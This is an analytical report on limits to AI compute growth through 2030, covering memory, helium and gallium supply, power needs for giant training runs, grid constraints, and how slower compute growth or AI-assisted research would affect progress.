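A price rise slows growth less than its size suggests. Server makers have demanded up to 45% more for AI servers that customers had already ordered. At a price 45% higher, a fixed budget buys 31% less computing power. If computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year, the buyer falls behind by

ln(1.45) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.41 years

or about five months. A buyer who can raise more money loses less time.

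The price of memory alone matters less. Counterpoint expects the newest HBM to approach $4 per gigabit. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a chip like Nvidia's B300 would cost about $9,200. Nvidia's chips sell for several times as much, so the company could absorb part of the increase by accepting a lower profit margin.

But this calculation applies only while AI companies can get more memory by paying more. Once they have outbid most other customers, higher prices mainly move money from chip buyers to memory makers, and further growth requires new factories. No one has shown how close AI is to that point, because published figures don't separate the ordinary DRAM in AI servers from the rest.

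### Helium

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive gases. They have no good substitute for most of these uses. At Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, 40–50% of the factory's machines use helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

The war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026, and Iranian strikes damaged Ras Laffan, the gas complex that produces all of Qatar's helium. Qatar had produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey. Taiwan was especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imports of helium and similar gases from Qatar, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

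In March, Tom's Hardware described an industry tracking how many weeks its helium stocks would last. Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) quoted an executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chipmaking, who said the shortage was already affecting production at his company and others. A consultant warned that chipmakers might eventually shut down production.

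Eight months later, the predicted closures don't seem to have happened. A chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing, though this is weak evidence because a factory can reduce output without announcing it. Sales of AI chips are stronger evidence. They were still growing fast in the third quarter, so any loss of production was too small to reverse that growth.

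Chipmakers drew on their stockpiles and found other suppliers. The US supplied under 4% of Taiwan's purchases of helium and similar gases in 2025 and nearly 60% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *晶片製造少不了 供應卻吃緊 美能源部將氦氣列關鍵材料清單* (UDN). *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) describes the same change in South Korea and Japan, despite China's temporary ban on its own helium exports.

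Chipmakers could do this because they use only about a fifth of the world's helium, roughly 38 million cubic metres a year, and the world would still produce about 127 million without Qatar. At the 2025 base price of $12 per cubic metre, the chip industry's helium would cost about $460 million a year. Spot prices tripled during the war, but even at three times the base price the bill would be only $1.4 billion, which DRAM makers alone earn in less than a day.

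Other users had to manage with less helium. One supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half the amount the lab had used the year before. Polar also faced rationing from one of its three suppliers but still planned to double its production.

Helium could still run short. Qatar expects to take at least three years to fully restore Ras Laffan, and most American helium comes from one plant in Wyoming. If Wyoming supplies about 20% of the world's helium, as Marketplace reports, losing it too would leave less than half of the 2025 supply. Suppliers can also struggle to replace a lost source quickly, because they have to ship liquid helium at about −269 °C.

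Identified helium resources total about 40 billion cubic metres by Goodin's figures, enough for roughly 210 years at the 2025 rate of production. The immediate risk to supply comes from relying on so few plants.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in lasers, radio chips and power electronics. AI processors are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would mainly affect the equipment around them.

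China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. American consumption hardly changed, according to the US Geological Survey (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*).

| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium consumed | 18,700 kg | 19,000 kg |
| Gallium metal imported | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg |
| Average import price per kilogram | $439 | $580 |

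US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, even though China banned direct sales to the United States for about eleven months of the year. Canada, Japan and Germany were already major suppliers, so much of the metal probably reached American buyers through other countries. The ban raised the price by about a third, but the metal imported in 2025 still cost only about $15 million. Imports of finished gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter, but they had been falling since 2022.

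The ban also covered germanium. China is the leading producer and exporter of germanium metal, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In November 2026 China extended the suspension of the ban, but only until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales for American military use, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

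China also restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and added further controls that October. Manufacturers use rare earths in the magnets of precision motors, including those in chipmaking machines. The threat helped push Washington towards a truce, which shows that Washington took the risk seriously. But China suspended the October controls within weeks, so they provide little evidence of how long chipmakers could manage without these materials. The gallium case is also limited evidence, because a ban that China enforced on every country would be much harder to get around.

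### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Economists and ecologists have long disagreed about whether scarcity stops growth. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the loser would pay the difference between the metals' 1980 and 1990 prices, adjusted for inflation. All five became cheaper, although the world's population grew by about 800 million, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

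Simon's win depended on the decade chosen. In 2010 Katherine Kiel and her co-authors used about a century of prices to repeat the bet for other ten-year periods, and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The original result is therefore poor evidence that materials always get cheaper.

The decades in which Ehrlich would have won don't show that scarcity stopped growth either, because the bet was on prices, not production. Copper prices rose sharply in the 2000s, for example, while mines produced more copper. A bet on ten-year price changes also doesn't show how much more memory or helium manufacturers can get over two or three years, which is what matters for AI.

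### Why new supply takes years

High prices encourage people to use less of a material, replace it or produce more of it, but some of these responses take much longer than others. Buyers can find another supplier within months, as Taiwan's chipmakers did with helium. Recycling takes longer because factories must install new equipment. Substitution can take longer still, since a chipmaker must show that a new material doesn't ruin its wafers. A substitute can also create a new dependence. Silicon-germanium can replace gallium arsenide in some circuits, but China's export ban covered both gallium and germanium.

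New production is usually slowest. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but the United States has recovered no primary gallium since 1987 and is still paying for demonstration plants. China can produce 1.6 million kilograms a year, almost twice what it made in 2025. A new producer therefore risks building a plant just before China lowers prices, which makes private investors reluctant to fund one.

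Memory makers have good reason to expand because they have customers willing to share that risk, but a factory they begin today will add little output before 2028 or 2029. A forecast of AI computing power for 2027 therefore has to assume a memory supply close to what is planned. A forecast for 2030 should allow for factories that companies haven't yet started to build, and for the possibility that they will build too many.

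## Could the largest training runs of 2030 be powered and carried out?

A training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the largest known run, looks feasible by the end of 2030 if a developer accepts a run of many months spread over several sites. It would need about 6 gigawatts (GW) of electricity if it lasted seven months, or about 20 GW if it lasted two. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 had about 1 GW of power for its computers.

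The most detailed case for feasibility is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a forecast Epoch AI published in August 2024. Evidence from the two years since has contradicted some of its assumptions.

### Four ceilings

Training compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, and Epoch AI asked whether this growth could continue until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming runs last two to nine months. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

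| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1–5 GW at one site |
| Power, several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2–45 GW across the United States |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20–400 million H100e for training |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Delays between steps that must happen in order |

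A training run can be no larger than the tightest of the four constraints allows. Taking all four into account, Epoch AI's researchers concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP were likely to be feasible, provided someone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the hardware. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers expected power to run short first and chips second. The ranges for power and data both start below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so there is a real chance that the largest feasible run will be smaller.

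### How much power the run needs

The calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 72 days on 16,000 H100 chips. Servers, networking and cooling raise the H100's rated 700 watts to about 1,700 watts per chip:

16,000 × 1,700 W = 27.2 MW

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs:

- Chips would do 1.28 times as much computation per joule each year, or about four times as much after six years.
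- Developers would train with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles the computation per joule.
- Runs would get 20% longer each year and last about three times as long by 2030, or roughly 216 days.

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) × 27.2 MW ≈ 5.7 GW

The first two changes save energy. A longer run draws less power at any moment but uses the same total electricity. The answer depends heavily on all three changes.

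| What fails to improve | Power needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7 GW |
| Number format (stays at 16 bits) | 11 GW |
| Run length (stays at 72 days) | 17 GW |
| Chip efficiency (stays at the H100's level) | 23 GW |
| All three | 136 GW |

With H100 chips, the run would need more than the roughly 20 GW that all US data centres used on average in 2024. Nvidia's B200 already does about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule, and if efficiency improved no further, the run would need about 14 GW. Training with 4-bit numbers, which Epoch AI left out as unproven, could roughly halve any of these figures that don't assume 16 bits.

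### Where the electricity would come from

In 2024 no user drew several gigawatts at one site. The largest aluminium smelters use about 1 GW, and the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia had a combined connection capacity of about 5 GW. Only 27 American power plants had a capacity above 2.5 GW, and long-term contracts already committed much of their output. Epoch AI thought a campus of 2 to 5 GW was feasible by 2030 and one above 10 GW was unlikely.

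A developer that uses several sites can draw on more of the grid. Epoch AI's central estimate had US data-centre capacity growing 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest company might control a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

Power plants are cheap compared with chips. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt they draw. The United States has also expanded its generating capacity quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010.

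Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, not counting permits and any wait for turbines. New plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, transformers took up to two years to arrive, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete.

### Training across several sites

A model trains on its data in batches. After each batch, the chips calculate how every weight should change and apply the changes. Data centres in different places can each process part of a batch and then exchange results, so they need to communicate only once per batch.

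Distance between data centres would not prevent a training run at the planned scale. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre linking the main American data-centre regions. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange of data requires two circuits, so about 240 million exchanges fit into 300 days. With one exchange per batch and 60 million tokens per batch, the figure rumoured for GPT-4, that would allow a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

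The volume of data is more restrictive. A single network switch carrying 51.2 terabits per second would need about five seconds to exchange updates for a model with 16 trillion weights, which would limit a run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Operators can install many switches in parallel, and switches keep improving. Epoch AI estimated that the links available by 2030 would support a run of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips.

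Google has already trained one model, Gemini Ultra, across several data centres, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained on multiple clusters. Google didn't disclose how far apart the Gemini Ultra sites were, so that run is weak evidence that training could span a continent.

### Will developers have enough data?

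Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, which says that a given amount of compute produces the best model when developers use about 20 tokens of data per weight. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. With N weights and D tokens, the compute is therefore

C = 6 × N × D = 6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, roughly 50 times as many as Llama 3 used. The indexed web contained roughly 500 trillion tokens, not counting duplicates. Using all of that text once would be enough for a run of about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

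Images and video might add 400 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Developers can also reuse good text several times, though they have to discard much of the web as low quality. Because of these uncertainties, estimates of the data ceiling span a factor of more than 1,000.

Reinforcement learning has since made it possible to use a lot of compute with little human text. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, developers of leading models could exhaust public human-written text before 2027 but still have enough data until 2030. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 learned from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. It generated trillions of tokens attempting these problems, which the developers used for further training.

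Generating synthetic data can take about as much compute as training on it. Suppose a model with N weights generates training text for a new model that will receive ten times as much training compute. The new model has √10 times as many weights, so training it takes about 6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N FLOP per token. To produce text good enough for the larger model, the older one generates long chains of reasoning, so each useful token takes about ten times as much compute to generate, or 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP.

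Doubling the compute is a modest increase compared with the growth developers are planning, and they can generate the text at scattered sites. Ensuring its quality is harder, because a computer can check a mathematical answer or run a program but can't reliably judge a business plan. If the checks are unreliable, extra compute may stop improving the data.

### The latency limit

Adding chips can't speed up training indefinitely, because some of the work has to happen in order. Each batch passes through the model's layers one after another, forward and then backward, and the next batch can't start until the current one has updated the weights. Even with unlimited chips, each layer takes time to start its calculations and pass results between chips.

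Larger batches reduce the number of steps. But above a certain point, which researchers call the critical batch size, more text in each batch hardly improves the resulting update. The shortest possible training time is

T = t × L × D ÷ B

where t is the delay per layer in each step, L the number of layers, D the number of training tokens and B the number of tokens per batch. Epoch AI put t at about 110 microseconds within one server and up to 400 across a very large cluster.

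For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, its assumptions about model shape give about 420 layers. With 820 trillion tokens in batches of 60 million, training takes nearly 14 million steps. The unavoidable delays add up to 7 to 27 days, well within a run of several months. They would take up all of a nine-month run only at more than ten times this scale.

The calculation covers training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish a task before anyone can score it. If models learn from tasks that take them hours or days, each update will take longer and the latency ceiling could be much lower.

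### Later forecasts need more power

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects by extrapolation that the largest training run in 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 GW. That is half the compute and almost twice the power of the 2024 forecast.

Shorter runs could explain the difference. The report cites evidence that leading training runs have settled at around two months. With 60-day runs, the 2024 method gives about 10 GW for 10²⁹ FLOP and 20 GW for 2 × 10²⁹.

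It is uncertain whether the 1.4-fold annual growth in run length has ended, because few developers disclose how long they train. In a joint forecast, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) assumed that run length would grow more slowly, by 10–20% a year, and estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. They did not model whether anyone could supply that much power.

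### What companies have built

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available for computing hardware, excluding cooling. About 80% of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | Main user | November 2026 | When complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
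| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft and OpenAI | – | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | – | 1,750 MW (2028) |

Campuses have therefore reached the low end of the 1 to 5 GW forecast for 2030 four years early. Excluding power for cooling, the 5.7 GW run needs about 4.7 GW. Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico would together provide 4.0 GW in 2028 if Microsoft gave up its part of Fairwater.

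Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The builders' plans imply slower growth, from about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, or a doubling every ten months. Projects that haven't started could raise the 2028 figure.

Colossus 2 provides a check on the efficiency assumption. Epoch AI (2026) expects the completed site to have 1.82 million H100e, or about 840 watts each. The 2024 calculation used about 1,370 watts before cooling. The assumed rate would deliver this 1.6-fold improvement in two years, so efficiency is on schedule or slightly behind.

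Construction has fallen slightly behind schedule. Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, but in November it had only enough power for about 1.1 million.

The assumption about chip supply has held. Epoch AI expected production to grow 30–100% a year and new chips to get 44% faster each year, which together would multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 a year. In the latest year, it grew by a factor of 2.6.

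### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the main Texas grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more.

Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, reported that developers had asked for 474 GW of power from the Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centres. The highest demand the grid has ever met is 91 GW.

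Many of these projects will never be built. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66 GW, in its top category and excluded 373 others, totalling 302 GW, from its first connection study. Even the projects in the top category would draw almost three quarters as much power as the record peak demand, so Texas would need a great deal of new generation to serve them.

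Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres in September, and the state resumed issuing them in mid-November. As of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reported that the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast.

A four-month delay would have a limited effect on a forecast for 2030. If power for the largest runs grows 2.2-fold a year and every site in the country is delayed by four months, developers have about 23% less power on any given date. A pause lasting years would be far more serious.

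Some companies can avoid the grid. The Texas order may not cover sites that generate all their own power or lie outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build their own off-grid supply. Developers can also build abroad. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100e at the start of 2028.

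### Will anyone put that much into one run?

The 2024 forecast's least accurate assumption has been that a single run could use about 26% of all AI computing capacity. *AI in 2030* puts the actual share at about 2.5%. The forecast assumed that Google alone had a third of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI later estimated that Google and Meta together own about a third and use roughly half of that for their leading AI laboratories. The forecast also assumed that one run could use 80% of a developer's compute, but the available share is far smaller because experiments take up much of the compute, as Epoch AI found at OpenAI.

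A long run at 6 GW would still be possible under the more realistic assumption that OpenAI puts a quarter of its power into one run. OpenAI would then need 24 GW in total. To reach that by the end of 2030, its power would have to grow 66% a year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and it roughly tripled in 2025. A two-month run at 20 GW would require 80 GW in total. One company is unlikely to have that much, since Epoch AI and EPRI consider just over 100 GW plausible for all the world's AI by 2030.

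Developers may also choose to make their runs smaller than they could. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used about 100 times as much training compute for each numbered generation of GPT as for the one before, until GPT-5. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been disappointed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

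Companies have kept building data centres, so capacity has grown faster than the known training runs. A site with a million H100e, about the size of the largest in 2026, could perform 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in six months at 40% of its peak speed, which is 25 times the largest known run.

Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long". Developers have disclosed too little about recent runs to show whether it has. The largest known run, Grok 4's in 2025, was above the trend of fourfold annual growth that the 2024 forecast assumed. If no run has exceeded it by the end of 2026, training compute would then have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

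## Would slower growth in compute slow AI progress?

Slower growth in compute would slow AI progress, unless AI takes over enough of AI research to make up the difference. The size of the slowdown depends on whether better training methods also need more compute. Suppose training compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, roughly what better chips alone would allow, instead of fourfold. AI progress would continue at about 60–70% of its recent pace if methods kept improving as fast as before, but at only about a quarter of that pace if improvements in methods slowed in proportion to compute growth.

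### How compute reduces error

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted the most widely used scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the error added by having too few weights, and the third is the error added by having too little text. A and B are fitted constants, and the exponents α and β set how quickly these two errors shrink as N and D grow.

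The study put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, so a developer has to divide it between a larger model and more text. With the best division, both error terms shrink at the same rate:

loss − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α + β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a smaller exponent, 0.093, using different training text and a different way of dividing it into tokens.

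| Increase in compute | Reducible error left, exponent 0.154 | Reducible error left, exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 70% | 81% |
| 100× | 49% | 65% |
| 1,000× | 35% | 53% |
| 1,000,000× | 12% | 28% |

Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of whatever error is left, so steady progress on this measure takes exponentially growing compute.

### Are the returns too small?

Dettmers takes this need for exponentially growing resources as a reason to expect progress to end soon. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar objection in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In OpenAI's scaling data from 2020, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. Ord points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew so steeply. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given quality about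 threefold a year, but that each further gain in quality still multiplies the compute needed by as much as before.

OpenAI's 2020 formula had no term for irreducible error, which makes the returns to compute look somewhat worse than they are. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute with the Chinchilla exponent and about 1,700 times as much with the smaller exponent, so the returns are poor on any of these measures.

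But small reductions in loss have accompanied large gains on tasks. According to Ord, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the previous model. The Chinchilla exponent implies that each step removed only about half of the reducible error, yet users could easily see the improvement. Ord accepts that real-world value may rise much faster than the technical measures, and that revenue might even grow faster than costs.

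Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tested how task performance depends on compute. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because training methods are nearly the same within a family. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by a roughly constant factor. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, but less so after the researchers corrected for how each developer had divided compute between model size and training data. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

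The results are similar on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a slope that implies a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That is slightly less than the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8.

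Useful ability can therefore improve steadily despite diminishing returns in loss, as long as compute, or a substitute for it, keeps growing.

### How quickly do methods improve?

Better methods are the main substitute for compute. When ability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods), its pace is proportional to

ln(yearly growth in compute) + ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

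The table applies this formula to a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year.

| Growth in efficiency | Pace of progress after the slowdown |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10-fold a year | 72% of the earlier pace |
| Stays at 3-fold a year | 58% |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 24% |

Anson Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of training language models had risen about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold from a study of the falling price of running open models. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold annual rise from time horizons.

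Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is tenfold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Together, the uncertainty ranges of the published estimates he reviewed run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

The estimates differ partly because the threefold figure from 2024 covers only pretraining, while Ho's tenfold guess covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason. Developers have published too little about the compute they use in those stages for anyone to measure a trend.

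The data on pretraining are also thin. One approach picks a level of ability and plots how much compute successive models needed to reach it, but often only a handful of models qualify. One such fit gave a 30,000-fold improvement a year. Other approaches use more models but assume all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this false assumption could make the rate in Ho's 2024 study as much as nine times too high.

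Catching up also takes less compute than leading. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model. Estimates based on how little compute followers need to match earlier performance can therefore overstate how far the leaders could advance without more compute.

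Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text generated by other models.

### Do better methods depend on more compute?

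Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which inventions had produced the gains. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

Together, all the improvements the researchers tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7. Even with published estimates for data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total saving at small scale stayed below 100-fold. Ho's 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold saving from 2012 to 2023.

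Much of the gap closes if some methods save more compute in larger training runs. As Gundlach and colleagues trained the models to lower losses, which takes more compute, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a total saving of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text.

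A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose reducible error falls as C^(−a) with an old design and as C^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger than a. At compute C, the new design saves a factor of

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

The saving grows as long as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything new. A chart of efficiency over time would then show steady algorithmic progress, but that progress would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

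The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reasoning models and everything else invented after 2023. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than methods whose savings grow with scale.

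Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may also have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work with the compute they had.

Finding new methods also takes compute. Final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the share was similar for Chinese developers and for the team behind the open model family OLMo 3. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and confirm. A compute shortage would therefore affect both final training runs and the search for better methods.

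### A forecast with slower compute

Whitfill and colleagues turned this dependence into a forecast. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods M. Efficiency improves according to

dM/dt ∝ X^λ × M^(1−φ)

Here X is the compute that developers spend on experiments, λ is the payoff from more experiments, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If X grows at a steady rate, the growth of M settles at

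growth rate of M = (λ/φ) × growth rate of X

The researchers assume that developers keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. If total research compute then grows half as fast, methods also improve half as fast, and so does the time horizon.

OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at almost the same rate between 2018 and 2025. If that relationship held and compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, time horizons would double about every two years instead of every seven months.

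Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would come about seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the 80% rate because more of the progress needed to reach it would come after the slowdown begins.

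The forecast assumes that only compute for experiments limits progress on better methods. Adding human researchers to the model does not change the forecast if hiring slows as much as compute growth. But the assumption rules out any speed-up from AI systems doing research, and the paper says the model would stop applying if such a speed-up began.

The supposed link between compute and time horizons may also be weakening. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR figures in which the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. Unless growth in compute accelerated by as much, something else contributed to the faster doubling.

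The forecast cannot be tested yet because spending on compute has not slowed. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year in November 2026, even faster than OpenAI's.

### Can AI research itself?

AI progress could outlast the growth of its inputs if AI did enough of the research. Better models would find better methods, which would produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when this feedback could make progress accelerate with no growth in compute or human staff. They find that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

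- The return to research: how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
- The gain in ability from efficiency: about 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, or 2.7.
- The gain in research productivity from ability: the proportional increase for each extra ECI point.

The last of these must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The researchers assumed the benefit was close to zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 ECI points below Claude Opus 4.8, came out. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

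This result depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold. The table shows the strength of the feedback for each combination, assuming research effort triples every year. A value above 1 means progress would accelerate on its own.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | AI doubles research productivity | AI quadruples it |
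|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and it is probably too generous. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The gain also measures how fast engineers work, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, in which case each unit of effort produces less progress than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

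The feedback seems to be getting stronger. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. But merging more code doesn't necessarily mean discovering better methods.

### Can AI researchers replace people and chips?

How much automation can speed up research depends on how easily the inputs to research can replace one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and above 1 it can do without any one of them. Between 0 and 1, the scarcest input eventually limits research output.

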